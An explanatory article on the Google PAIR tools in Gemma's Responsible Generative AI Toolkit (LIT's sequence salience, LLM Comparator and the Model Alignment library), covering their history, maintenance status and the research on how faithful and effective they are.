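# Google PAIR's tools in the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit for Gemma

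## What Google released, PAIR's part in it, and how it was received

Gemma is a family of language models that Google lets anyone download. The first two, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, came out on 21 February 2024 and were small enough to run on a laptop. Google released them alongside the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, a collection of guidance pages and software for developers who build applications on such models. Three of the toolkit's programs come from People + AI Research (PAIR), a research group at Google. The Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) helps a developer find the part of a prompt that leads to a bad answer. The Model Alignment library rewrites a prompt based on the developer's feedback. LLM Comparator helps a developer compare the answers of two models, or one model's answers to two versions of a prompt.

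Gemma passed one billion downloads in August 2026, as *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) announced. The main line has reached Gemma 4, and Google keeps adding specialised models. In December 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) described one that predicts how cells respond to drugs.

### Why open weights leave safety work to the developer

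People who download Gemma get its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can filter requests, screen answers and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Those controls don't apply when somebody else runs a copy. Google's launch-day post, *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), acknowledged that many AI safety tools of the time assumed restricted access to a model and extra controls such as query filters. Google wrote that it had therefore held Gemma to a higher bar for the risk of abuse than its own closed models.

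The same post explains why Google called Gemma "open" and avoided "open source". Anyone could get the weights for free, change them and publish the result, but only under Google's terms of use, which required developers to avoid harmful uses. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) explains that the fourth generation, released in April 2026, uses Apache 2.0 instead. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence with no clause about harmful uses, so developers now face even fewer restrictions on how they use the weights.

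Google does some of the safety work before release. For the first Gemma models, it filtered certain personal information out of the training data, tuned the models on human feedback and had testers try to provoke bad behaviour. But Google can't know what each application is for, and a crime writer's assistant needs different limits from a homework helper for children. Developers therefore have to write their own safety policy, which the toolkit defines as a written statement of what an application should and should not generate. According to the model card (the data sheet that comes with a model) for *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind tested the models without any safety filters and encourages developers to add safeguards that fit their own product policies.

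The prompt is usually the easiest place to apply a policy. Most applications put a user's words into a prompt template, a reusable instruction with gaps that the application fills in for each request. Google used a restaurant adviser as its example in the toolkit's 2024 page on model behaviour. The template opens with an instruction to analyse a menu item, continues with three worked examples, and ends with gaps for the diner's likes, the diner's dislikes and the dish. Because the fixed text goes out with every request, one mistake in it can spoil the advice for every diner. All three of PAIR's tools can help with prompt templates.

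### What the toolkit contains

The home page of Google's *Responsible Generative AI Toolkit* has four parts, which follow an application from planning to use.

| Part | Guidance | Software from PAIR | Other software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Writing safety policies, planning mitigations, security, model cards | none | none |
| Alignment | Tuning a model's weights on example answers or on human feedback | LIT, Model Alignment library | none |
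| Evaluation | Safety benchmarks, red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its failures) | LLM Comparator | none |
| Safeguards | Building a classifier for one's own policy | none | ShieldGemma, SynthID Text, Checks AI Safety, Google Cloud's text moderation service, Perspective API |

Developers use PAIR's software while they are still changing an application and checking the changes. It doesn't block anything once the application is running; safeguards from elsewhere in Google do that. ShieldGemma is a set of classifiers, built on Gemma 2, that check text going into or coming out of a model. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* lists the four kinds of harm they check for: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. SynthID Text puts a hidden watermark into the text a model generates so that software can recognise it later.

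Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service runs until 31 December 2026, and Google offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) is about how researchers had also come to depend on it to measure toxicity.

### Three releases in 2024

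The February 2024 version was much smaller than the current one. Google limited it to English and to models that take text and return text. It included guidance on policies, tuning, safeguards and evaluation, as well as LIT and a method for building safety classifiers from few examples. Google's launch announcement, *Gemma*, listed the classifier method first among the toolkit's offerings.

That method comes from *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023), a Google Research paper. A safety classifier is a model that labels whether a piece of text breaks a policy, and training one usually takes thousands or even millions of labelled examples. The researchers instead kept a large language model's weights fixed and trained only a short run of vectors placed in front of the input, ten in most experiments. With Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM, 80 labelled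 examples were often enough to match or beat earlier classifiers. On one set of deliberately tricky offensive messages, the 80-example version scored 0.77 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards catching offensive messages without raising false alarms. An older model, BERT, had scored 0.67 after training on 24,000 examples. The smaller T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters, scored 0.18 on the same test with 80 examples and needed 2,000 to reach 0.91. It did well with 80 on two of three easier tasks about neutral answers, but needed far more on most of the datasets. Both of the first Gemma models were smaller than T5 XXL, so a developer in February 2024 had little reason to expect 80 examples to be enough.

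The second release came on 14 May 2024. *Introducing PaliGemma, Gemma 2, and an Upgraded Responsible AI Toolkit* (Warkentin, Zhai and Peran, 2024) announced that Google was making LLM Comparator open source and adding it to the toolkit. The announcement included a demonstration comparing Gemma 1.1 with Gemma 1.0.

The third release followed on 23 October 2024, when *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM* (Mullins, 2024) announced SynthID Text, the Model Alignment library and an easier way to run LIT on Google Cloud. piwheels' *model-alignment* (2024) dates the library's first version to 13 May, a day before the second release, and version 0.2 to 7 October.

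Google now presented the toolkit as something for any language model, as the title of the announcement suggests. For LIT this was partly a change of label, since the notes to version 1.1.1 in PAIR's *Releases* already list GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral next to Gemma as models whose prompts LIT could analyse. Mullins described the new connection to Gemini, Google's closed model, as "generation only". LIT can send Gemini a prompt and show the answer, but it can't compute salience scores, which estimate how strongly each piece of the prompt influenced the answer. Those scores are the main reason to debug a prompt in LIT, and to get them developers still need a model whose weights they can access.

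### PAIR's part

PAIR's name hardly appears in Google's announcements, which refer to Google as a whole. The first version of the toolkit credits "various teams across Google" and lists 24 people without identifying their teams. The attribution to PAIR comes from the tools' own pages, which make it explicit. The *LLM Comparator* page describes the program as the PAIR team's work, and the *Model Alignment* page introduces a library "from the PAIR team". LIT's code is in PAIR's public collection, and in 2022 James Wexler, one of LIT's developers, wrote to users on behalf of "the PAIR team" on PAIR's *lit-annoucements* mailing list.

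People who made PAIR's tools also helped put the first toolkit together. On its *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* page, PAIR asks researchers to cite a 2024 paper on debugging prompts with salience scores. That paper has six authors, including Ian Tenney, Ryan Mullins and Minsuk Kahng, and all of them are among the 24 names listed for the toolkit. The LLM Comparator paper has ten authors, four of whom are also on that list. Mullins was still presenting the toolkit to developers eight months later. He wrote the October announcement and had published LIT 1.3 the day before it.

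PAIR's part in the classifier method is less clear. Three of the paper's eight authors (Lucas Dixon, Nithum Thain and Ann Yuan) are on the toolkit's list, and Dixon and Yuan also co-wrote papers on PAIR's tools. But the paper lists their affiliation only as Google Research, so it seems safer to credit Google Research.

LIT, by far the oldest of the three tools, appeared in 2020 as the Language Interpretability Tool, a program for inspecting models that process language. PAIR added preliminary support for images and tables in November 2021, and in December 2022 it changed "Language" to "Learning" in the name to reflect the wider scope. Version 1.1 was the first that could explain text a model had generated, which the toolkit needed. PAIR's pages for LIT and LLM Comparator carry the notice that the program "is not an official Google product" and describe each as a research project by a small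 team. Google nevertheless recommends both to developers on its toolkit pages. The notice matters to anyone planning to rely on them, given what has happened to the tools since.

### Reception

Coverage in 2024 focused mostly on the models and usually gave the toolkit one sentence relaying Google's description. VentureBeat mentioned it in February alongside the licence. Lambert's *Google ships it* (2024) opened by quoting Google's paragraph on Gemma and its supporting tools. When LLM Comparator came out in May, Krill reported it as an addition to the toolkit. Aragon Research's *Google Introduces Gemma 2 Responsible AI Toolkit* went a little further and summarised the toolkit's functions and purpose, again following Google's description.

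The most pointed comment on launch day came from the developer Simon Willison (Willison, in *Gemma*), who objected to a licence clause requiring users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. He said one of the main benefits of running your own model is that nobody can update it and break prompts you have carefully tested. He later added that such clauses weren't uncommon. His complaint wasn't about PAIR's tools, but a developer would want those tools after a model update, to check whether the answers to the same prompts had got worse.

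Institutions have also said little about the toolkit. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists it in a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, under the title *Google Responsible AI Toolkit*. The entry describes the toolkit's four parts in terms close to Google's own. It includes no use cases but invites readers to submit one. A disclaimer states that the OECD has neither vetted nor endorsed the tools in the catalogue, so the listing is evidence only that the toolkit exists.

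There are only modest signs that people use the tools. Grover's *Smarter than a 5th Grader* is a walkthrough of LLM Comparator on Google's cloud platform. ecosyste.ms' *lit-nlp*, a page of statistics on LIT's Python package, shows 6,641 downloads in the month before December 2026 and two other packages that depend on it. Download counts include automated installations, so the number of people who downloaded it is probably much smaller. Because the toolkit as a whole has had so little outside testing, evidence for the tools has to come from the papers behind them and from other researchers' work on the same methods.

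### What is still maintained

Google's links to the toolkit have become less prominent. Google's *Gemma Model Card* from 2024 listed the toolkit first under resources. The Gemma 4 card still links to it, but near the end, in a line about misinformation and misuse, while the links at the top go to the code, the launch post, the documentation and the technical report. In November 2026, the main menu of the documentation site, Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models*, had entries for running and fine-tuning the models but none for the toolkit.

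LLM Comparator is the only one of the three PAIR tools that PAIR has formally retired. PAIR made the code repository a read-only archive on 12 February 2026, so anyone can still copy and run the program, but PAIR no longer accepts corrections there. PAIR's list of projects still marked it as an archive in August. Work had slowed well before the archiving. In spring 2025, the latest change recorded by ecosyste.ms was from 11 February of that year. As of June 2026, the toolkit's own pages did not mention any of this. Google's *LLM Comparator* page still recommended the program and linked to the demo, a notebook and the archived repository. For developers who want something newer, Google also offers Stax, an experimental tool for evaluating the output of language models.

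PAIR has not archived LIT, but at the start of December 2026 the latest version was still 1.3.1, which Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024) dates to 20 December 2024. In April 2026 the main branch of the code had only six changes beyond Mullins's *v1.3* of October 2024. As of February 2026, nothing had been posted to the announcements mailing list after September 2023. The description of LIT as "under active development" on its page is weak evidence, because the archived LLM Comparator page has nearly the same phrase.

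The Model Alignment library has had the least work of all. Version 0.2 was still the newest in June 2026, and PAIR's *Model Alignment* repository had four commits (recorded sets of changes) in total as of that April. PAIR hasn't archived the repository. One of the code examples on its page still connects to PaLM, Google's line of models before Gemini.

Google offers notebooks for all three tools. These are web pages where a developer can run the code step by step without installing anything locally. In June 2026, Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT* still offered its notebook and a guided tutorial. The saved output in Google's *Using LIT with Gemma*, the web version of that notebook, begins with an error message about package dependencies from pip, Python's package installer. Pip often prints this message even when the installation has otherwise worked. But LIT's code has barely changed since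 2024, while the packages used with it have, so a developer who opens the notebook now may have to resolve version conflicts before running the first prompt.

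## Finding the part of a prompt that causes a bad answer

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes LIT as a browser-based program for finding out why a language model made a prediction, when it performs poorly and how it responds to controlled changes in the input. LIT's salience maps originally explained the labels that classifiers assign. PAIR later extended them to generated text with Sequence Salience, the module the toolkit uses to debug prompts.

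### The procedure

A developer first loads a model and some example prompts, either their own or the samples that come with LIT. LIT sends the prompts to the model and shows the answers. When an answer looks wrong, the developer opens it in Sequence Salience and chooses whether to divide the text into tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes), words, sentences, lines or paragraphs. Google's codelab, a hands-on tutorial for Gemma, recommends starting with the largest sensible units and then moving to smaller ones. The developer then clicks on the suspect part of the answer, and LIT displays a heatmap over everything before it, including the earlier part of the answer. Darker passages have higher salience scores. The developer can edit the prompt in the same window, generate a new answer and compare the two side by side.

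A developer can also type in the answer they wanted, instead of selecting text the model wrote, and see which parts of the prompt matter most for it. This can help them decide, for instance, which instruction to reinforce.

### How LIT calculates the scores

Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, describe the calculation. LIT runs the model over the prompt and the answer together and records how probable the model finds each token of the answer, given everything before it. It then adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities for the tokens the developer selected. The total is the loss, L, which is large when the model finds the selected text unlikely:

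$$L = -\sum_{t \in T} \log p(y_t \mid \text{all tokens before } y_t)$$

Here T is the set of selected positions and y_t is the token at position t.

Inside the model, each input token i is represented by a list of numbers, its embedding e_i. LIT differentiates the loss with respect to that embedding. The result is the gradient g_i, a list of the same length that gives how fast the loss changes as each number in the embedding changes. LIT offers two ways of turning the gradient into a single score:

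$$\text{Grad L2 norm: } s_i = \lVert g_i \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j g_{ij}^2} \qquad\qquad \text{Grad} \cdot \text{Input: } s_i = g_i \cdot e_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\, e_{ij}$$

Grad L2 norm is the length of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in the embedding in the direction that affects the loss most. Grad · Input is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. It roughly estimates how much the loss would change if the embedding were all zeros, and it can be negative. The two methods can give very different scores. For example, if a token had a two-number embedding of (4, −3) and a gradient of (3, 4), its Grad L2 norm would be 5, but its Grad · Input would be 12 − 12 = 0. PAIR chose these methods because they score every preceding token in one run of the model, which keeps LIT fast enough for interactive use.

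LIT scores a sentence or paragraph by adding up the scores of its tokens, which favours long passages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 40-token paragraph of background scores 0.05 per token and a four-token instruction scores 0.4 per token. The paragraph's total is 2.0 and the instruction's is 1.6, so the paragraph looks darker even though each token of the instruction has eight times the score. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that summing can mislead, but say it wasn't a major problem in their own informal use. One of their reasons is that short segments such as punctuation don't get high scores. That isn't very reassuring, since the worry is that a short segment will score too low. A developer can check a short line by switching to word or token scores before ruling it out.

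### The restaurant example

One of the three worked examples in the restaurant adviser template from Google's guidance contains a mistake. The diner has a sweet tooth and dislikes onions and garlic, and the dish is onion soup. The analysis is correct that the soup contains onions, but the recommendation is "You have to try it." The template's writer copied that line from elsewhere and forgot to change it.

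The mistake shows up when the developer asks about quiche Lorraine for a diner who likes cheese and can't eat eggs. Gemma's 2-billion-parameter model correctly notes that the quiche contains eggs, then calls it "worth trying". The developer selects that recommendation and views the heatmap by sentence. In PAIR's *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, the darkest line is the instruction at the top of the prompt, followed by the analysis lines of the worked examples, led by the one about onion soup. Google's 2024 page on model behaviour describes a slightly different heatmap, in which the onion soup example's likes, analysis and recommendation lines are all among the darkest. In PAIR's version, the heatmap leads the developer to the line just above the mistake, but the developer still has to read on and notice the contradiction.

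Once the developer changes the faulty recommendation to "Avoid", Gemma's response advises the diner to avoid the quiche, but its reasoning still contains errors. It describes the eggs and cheese in the dish as foods "which you don't like", although the diner can't eat eggs and likes cheese.

Google then adds two principles, plain-language rules that guide the model's answers, below the opening instruction. One calls for a brief analysis, and the other requires the analysis and recommendation to be clear about whether the dish suits someone with a dietary restriction. Gemma now answers that the dish contains eggs, which the diner can't eat, and is "Not suitable for you." In the new heatmap, the principle about dietary restrictions and the model's own analysis both strongly influence the recommendation. Google takes this as further reassurance that the model gives the right answer for the right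 reason.

In PAIR's tutorial, the heatmap was a poor guide to whether an edit had worked. It looked "largely the same" after the repair, although the recommendation had gone from wrong to right. When PAIR moved the principles from the top of the prompt to just after the worked examples, the heatmap changed dramatically, but the recommendation stayed much the same apart from being terser. The developer had to read the new answer to judge the edit, and that answer covered only one diner and one dish.

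### The arithmetic example

The third case study uses a word problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The problem asks how much money a carnival booth has left after taking in $1,000 over five days and paying $105 for rent and ingredients. The prompt already contains both totals, so the model only has to subtract. Gemma 2B answered $995 instead of $895.

The heatmap was diffuse, with similar scores for the numbers in the final sum and for all the earlier answers. PAIR suggested that the model "isn't quite sure what to pay attention to". However, the heatmap for the correct answer, which PAIR supplied as a target, looked much the same. GSM8K includes markers to show where a model should call a calculator. When PAIR removed these from the prompt, the heatmap became much sharper and focused on the right numbers, but the answer was still wrong. Gemma 7B produced a similar heatmap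 and also got the sum wrong.

Tenney and colleagues concluded that the model had trouble with arithmetic itself and might need a calculator. That seems reasonable, and it helps a developer to know that the prompt isn't the cause. But the case is also a reason not to treat a sharp heatmap as a sign that the model has understood the task.

### Do the scores reflect what the model used?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. Tenney and colleagues write that most salience methods "do not causally predict model behavior" and recommend the scores only as a heuristic for where to look. Their paper contains case studies but no trial with users, so it doesn't show whether developers find mistakes faster with the heatmap than by rereading the prompt.

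The scores are likely to differ from the effect of an edit, because a gradient describes a tiny change to an embedding, while developers make larger changes such as deleting sentences and rewriting instructions. Gradients can also shrink towards zero in a model that fits its task well, even for text that affects the answer.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested salience methods on text classifiers when they knew which tokens mattered. They added made-up tokens to the training data so that these tokens alone determined the label. Classifiers trained this way scored at least 99.7% on new texts containing the tokens, while classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than chance. The first group must therefore have used the added tokens, so a faithful method should rank those tokens highest. Some popular methods did poorly even when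 the rule linking tokens to labels was simple, and small differences in how a score was computed had large effects. In one film review, Grad L2 norm gave the word "eastwood" the highest score of any token, while Grad · Input gave it the lowest. Tenney and colleagues cite the study as recommending Grad L2 norm as a good default, but the classifiers were BERT and an even older type of network, neither of which writes answers to long prompts.

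Newer results on large language models are mixed. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest and measured how much of the model's original prediction survived. They compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. In 18 of 56 English configurations, the high-scoring tokens did worse than random ones, mostly when the scores came from gradients, which tended to favour function words at the start of a sentence. Longer texts seemed to help in some cases. With Qwen 2.5, tokens chosen by gradient beat random ones 55% of the time on short film reviews and 91% on long ones.

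Basu and Chakraborty also found that the wording of a prompt affected how faithful the scores were. When GPT-2 had to judge how two sentences were logically related, tokens chosen by gradient beat random ones 15% of the time with one wording and 69% with another. A developer who rewrites a prompt may therefore change the heatmap's reliability as well as the answer. They also found no detectable correlation between how faithful the scores were and how well they matched the words people had marked as important. They tested this on only one dataset, but the result suggests that a heatmap that looks sensible isn't necessarily right.

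How well a scoring method appears to work can depend on the test. For Llama 3.2 on the same sentence-pair task, scores based on attention (the weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens) beat random ones 86% of the time when the researchers deleted the other tokens, but only 43% of the time when they replaced those tokens with words from other examples. For scores based on gradients, the figure barely changed, from 84% to 83%, so not every good result depends on the choice of test.

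Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested Llama and Mistral models, including on tasks where the model writes free text. They kept the expected share of the input the same for every method, because earlier tests had favored methods that kept more words. When they kept the high-scoring words, plain gradients and Grad · Input both beat random scores on average for both models. When they removed those words, the two methods beat random scores for one model and fell slightly below them for the other. Most methods had an advantage only when at least half of the text remained. Huang and Chan couldn't tell whether the models needed the extra context or the methods had put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, the results give weak support for a developer's looking only at the two or three darkest lines.

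The heatmap can also miss some of the prompt's influence when an answer includes reasoning. In the restaurant example, Gemma writes an analysis and then a recommendation based on it. When the developer selects the recommendation, LIT treats the analysis as fixed text, so the heatmap leaves out any influence the prompt had through the analysis. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that traces influence through such intermediate steps. The method was more faithful than direct scoring in all 40 comparisons on two question sets, by 11% on average. LIT users can roughly approximate it by hand by selecting the recommendation, then selecting the analysis to see what influenced that.

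### How practitioners use such tools

There is little evidence about how people use Sequence Salience itself. The closest evidence comes from *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023), whose authors include the LIT developers Mullins, Wexler and Tenney. The researchers interviewed 18 practitioners who worked with text data at a large technology company, then showed early design ideas to seven. The practitioners had nearly identical difficulties despite their different tasks. Even the self-described experts, whom the researchers called "perpetual intermediates", needed regular help with interpretability methods.

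Independent studies of other tools also found problems. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two tools for explaining predictions. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed industry practitioners and academic researchers, and reported low satisfaction with current methods for explaining language models. Neither study tested LIT, but it is easy to read too much into a heatmap, and LIT's users are probably prone to this too.

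### Where to run LIT, and why Gemini gets no scores

Developers can run LIT on their own computers, in Colab (Google's online notebook service) or on Google Cloud. The choice depends mostly on the model's size and who else needs access.

| Where the model runs | What the developer needs | Salience scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own computer | Enough memory for the model | Yes |
| Colab | A free GPU for Gemma 2B, a paid one for Gemma 7B | Yes |
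| Google Cloud, self-hosted | One server for LIT and one for each model, preferably with a GPU | Yes |
| Google's Gemini service | Permission to call Gemini | No |

Colab is the easiest way to try the restaurant example. Comparing Gemma 2B and 7B side by side takes more memory because both models have to be loaded at once, and PAIR recommends 40 GB. Google Cloud is better for a team because several people can log in to the same copy of LIT.

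Google's *LLM prompt debugging with the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) on GCP* explains the cloud setup. By default, the prompt and answer together can have at most 512 tokens, so developers with long templates need to raise the limit. Google tested the model server with only four model families, including Gemma, and warns that others may need adjustments. Gemma 4 came out more than a year after LIT's latest release, so it may well need adjustments too.

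A self-hosted model server can generate text, split text into tokens and compute salience for LIT. Through Gemini's interface, LIT can only generate text. Both salience formulas need the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, which LIT can't calculate without access to the model's internals. Developers can therefore edit Gemini prompts and compare the answers but can't get a heatmap, although LIT 1.3 is advertised in its release notes (mirrored by SourceForge, 2024) as a way to "interpret" Gemini.

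A developer could debug the prompt on Gemma and then use it with Gemini, but the heatmap would describe Gemma's behaviour, and Gemini might respond to different parts of the prompt. The developer could instead remove sentences from the prompt one at a time and see how Gemini's answer changes. This needs no gradients, but it takes many more calls to the model. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses removal to check its own scores for black-box models, but notes that a model can often produce a plausible answer from memory even after the important sentences are gone.

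## Rewriting a prompt from feedback

Once a developer knows which part of a prompt needs work, the Model Alignment library can help rewrite the prompt. The developer describes in plain language what was good or bad about an answer, and a language model uses that comment to produce a new version of the prompt. Google made this kind of revision by hand when it added two principles to the restaurant adviser's prompt.

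This library changes only the text of the prompt, whereas "alignment" usually means training a model to behave as people intend. Mullins introduced the library as help with writing prompts that enforce a company's business and content policies. Because it does no training, it also works with models whose weights the developer can't change, including Gemini. The drawback is that a model doesn't always follow its prompt.

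### Two ways to revise a prompt

PAIR explains the library with an example. The prompt template is "Give three uses for the following item: {item}", and the developer fills the gap with "scissors". The model's three answers are cutting paper, cloth and hair. The developer objects that the list has no creative uses.

The first route turns the objection into a principle, "Include at least one creative use for the item". A second model call then rewrites the prompt to fit the principle. When the developer runs the new prompt, the answer includes "Make paper snowflakes" instead of cutting hair.

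The developer can also praise an answer or rewrite it, and the model infers a principle from either. Each piece of feedback may add a principle, change a related one or delete one that it contradicts. Developers who aren't sure what to say can ask for suggested criticisms. For the scissors answer, the suggestions were that the first item was too general, that the items lacked supporting details, and that the first two were too similar. None of them was about creativity, so a developer who chose only from these suggestions would have ended up with a different prompt.

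In the second route, the model receives the prompt, the answer and the developer's comment, and returns a new prompt without first writing a principle. In PAIR's version of the example, it adds the words "including at least one creative use" to the instruction. This takes one model call per comment instead of two, but it doesn't produce a list of principles.

For a short prompt and a one-off correction like this one, the direct route is probably enough, because the developer can check the whole new prompt at a glance. A list of principles is more useful when the prompt is long or when several prompts need the same rules. Google says the list can also support a company's approach to transparency. The direct route saves fewer calls if the developer collects several principles before updating the prompt. Five comments would then take six calls with principles and five with the direct route.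 Developers can switch between the routes at any time, and they can use one model to answer and another to revise. For example, Google's notebook uses Gemini to revise prompts for Gemma 2.

### The study behind the principles

The first route comes from research that PAIR's developers helped carry out before they released the library. For *ConstitutionMaker*, Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) first watched eight professionals write principles for chatbots of their choice. The participants found it hard to see how a passable answer could be better, and when they did have a reaction, they struggled to turn it into a rule. Concrete rules about what should happen and when generally worked best.

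The researchers collected 79 principles from these sessions and follow-ups. Some always applied, such as "Limit responses to 20 words". Others applied only under a condition, such as a rule that a travel agent should produce an itinerary after collecting all the information it needs.

They then built ConstitutionMaker, a web tool that shows three possible answers at each turn of a conversation. The user can praise, criticise or rewrite any of them, and the tool turns that feedback into a principle. Fourteen professionals spent 20 minutes with it and 20 minutes with a reduced version, which showed one answer at a time and had them write the principles themselves. They worked on a holiday planner with one version and a meal planner with the other, then rated both versions on a seven-point scale.

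| Measure | ConstitutionMaker | Reduced version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principles guide the chatbot effectively | 5.79 | 4.00 |
| Easy to turn feedback into principles | 5.86 | 3.93 |
| Quick and efficient | 5.86 | 3.64 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 3.00 | 5.21 |
| Principles written per chatbot (a count) | 6.78 | 4.42 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and 12 of the 14 participants preferred the full tool. Participants' ratings of how varied their principles were did not differ significantly (p = 0.06).

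The ratings are good evidence that people found the tool easier to use, but weaker evidence that it produced better chatbots, because the researchers didn't have anyone else judge the results. The reduced version also lacked both the extra answers and the automatic principles, so the study can't separate their effects. Participants said that comparing answers helped them notice what they wanted, whereas PAIR's examples for the library show only one answer per request. ConstitutionMaker added each principle to the prompt verbatim, so the study didn't test the library's second call, in which a model rewrites the prompt.

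Participants using the reduced version often wrote principles that were too vague. One wrote "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences" but meant that the chatbot should ask about preferences and allergies before planning meals. Such principles often had no effect on the answers.

ConstitutionMaker occasionally caused the opposite problem. The holiday planner was already asking useful questions when one participant praised it for asking about budget. The tool turned this praise into the principle "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options", which made the chatbot worse because it then asked only about budget.

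Principles also conflicted in both versions of the tool. One participant asked for at least ten hotel recommendations, but later wanted a decision and wrote a principle asking for only one. The chatbot alternated between the two. Petridis and colleagues attribute these conflicts to people giving feedback on single turns instead of whole conversations. They also warn that a model may stop applying older principles as the list grows.

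### Learning a classification prompt from labelled examples

The library's third function, the Labeler, is for developers who already have labelled data. They might have comments marked as hateful or harmless and want a prompt that gets a model to apply the same labels. The Labeler starts with a simple question and improves it in rounds:

1. A model labels examples using the current prompt, and the Labeler samples some of its mistakes, three by default.
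2. A second model, preferably a larger one, explains what went wrong in each case.
3. The second model proposes edits, two per mistake by default. Each edit adds, changes or deletes a single principle.
4. The Labeler scores the resulting prompts on validation examples and keeps the best three for the next round.

*Constitutional Experts* (Petridis, Wedin et al., 2024) gives an example from a hate speech dataset. The first prompt had one rule for hateful comments and one for comments that are not hateful. Later rounds added rules about threats of violence against a group and hate speech against an individual, then reworded the original rules to mention characteristics such as race and religion. Over five versions, the prompt's F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.85, although two of the four edits did not change the rounded score.

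The researchers tested the method on six datasets. They used two of Google's PaLM 2 models, text-bison to label the examples and the larger text-unicorn to revise the prompts. They mainly compared the method with two other automatic prompt optimisers. ProTeGi rewrites a prompt in response to written criticism of its mistakes, and PromptBreeder evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. The researchers also tried simpler prompts, including one with eight worked examples, and LoRA, which tunes a model with less computation by training a small set of extra weights.

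| Dataset | ConstitutionalExperts | Better of the two rival optimisers | Eight examples | LoRA tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments, written to evade classifiers | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Toxic conversations, written to evade classifiers | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Breaches of OpenAI's content policies | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Hate speech | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
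| True and false political statements | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Sarcasm in Arabic tweets | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The paper reports an average relative F1 improvement of 10.9% over the best published baseline, or about 0.06 in absolute terms. More than half of this gain comes from the toxic conversations dataset, where both rival optimisers did worse than a prompt with eight examples. On three of the other datasets, the lead is 0.03 or less.

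The advantage also depends on the model. When text-unicorn did the labelling too, ProTeGi scored highest on hate speech and sarcasm, and the average gain over the better rival fell to about 3% by the same calculation. The larger model was much better at the tasks even without learned rules, so the rules improved its results less. Today's models are far stronger than either, so a developer will probably see a smaller gain than the paper's headline figure.

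The LoRA column may matter more for safety work, because tuning did far better on both sets of messages that people had written to get past a classifier. A developer who expects users to attack a filter and can tune the model has good reason to try tuning first.

The published figures come from a method with a step that the library seems to lack. The researchers grouped each dataset's examples by meaning into two or three clusters and trained a separate prompt for each. They then sent each new example to the prompt for the nearest cluster. PAIR's documentation describes a single prompt, with no clustering or routing. The loss is probably small, since this mixture of prompts improved F1 by only 2.0% on average. Without it, the method still beat its rivals by 8.7%. When text-unicorn did the labelling, the mixture lowered the score on toxic conversations from 0.84 to 0.78.

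### What goes wrong

Both the Labeler and the principle route can fit a prompt too closely to a few examples. Each Labeler edit responds to one mistake, with no record of earlier ones, and Petridis and colleagues warn that an edit may be too specific or erase something useful. The scissors principle works well for scissors, but the template accepts any item, and a developer may not want a model to suggest creative uses for bleach.

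Testing on more examples helps, but the Labeler's default of 100 validation examples is small. A prompt that is right 80% of the time could easily score 76% or 84% on a sample that small, a difference as large as the gains from single edits in the hate speech example. The Labeler also scores prompts by accuracy by default, which can mislead when one label is rare. If 5% of comments are hateful, a prompt that labels every comment harmless is 95% accurate. PAIR's sample code prints test-set accuracy after every round, so a developer who uses those numbers to pick the best round needs fresh examples for a fair final test.

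Contradictory rules are harder to fix automatically. The library can delete a principle when new feedback contradicts it, but in the hotel case that would have removed a rule the participant still wanted. He needed ten suggestions while browsing and one when choosing, so the solution was to add a condition to each rule. The Labeler can also produce contradictions. Its best prompt for political statements lists "true but misleading" statements under both labels, with only an unclear distinction about context to separate them. That prompt still beat the rival optimisers, so a prompt can score well even if its rules confuse a reader.

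The model that rewrites the prompt can also misinterpret the feedback. When the developer complained that the scissors list had no creative uses, the model specified "at least one". A developer who wanted three would have to notice and correct that. Such an error is easier to spot in a one-line principle than in a long rewritten prompt, which is another argument for the first route.

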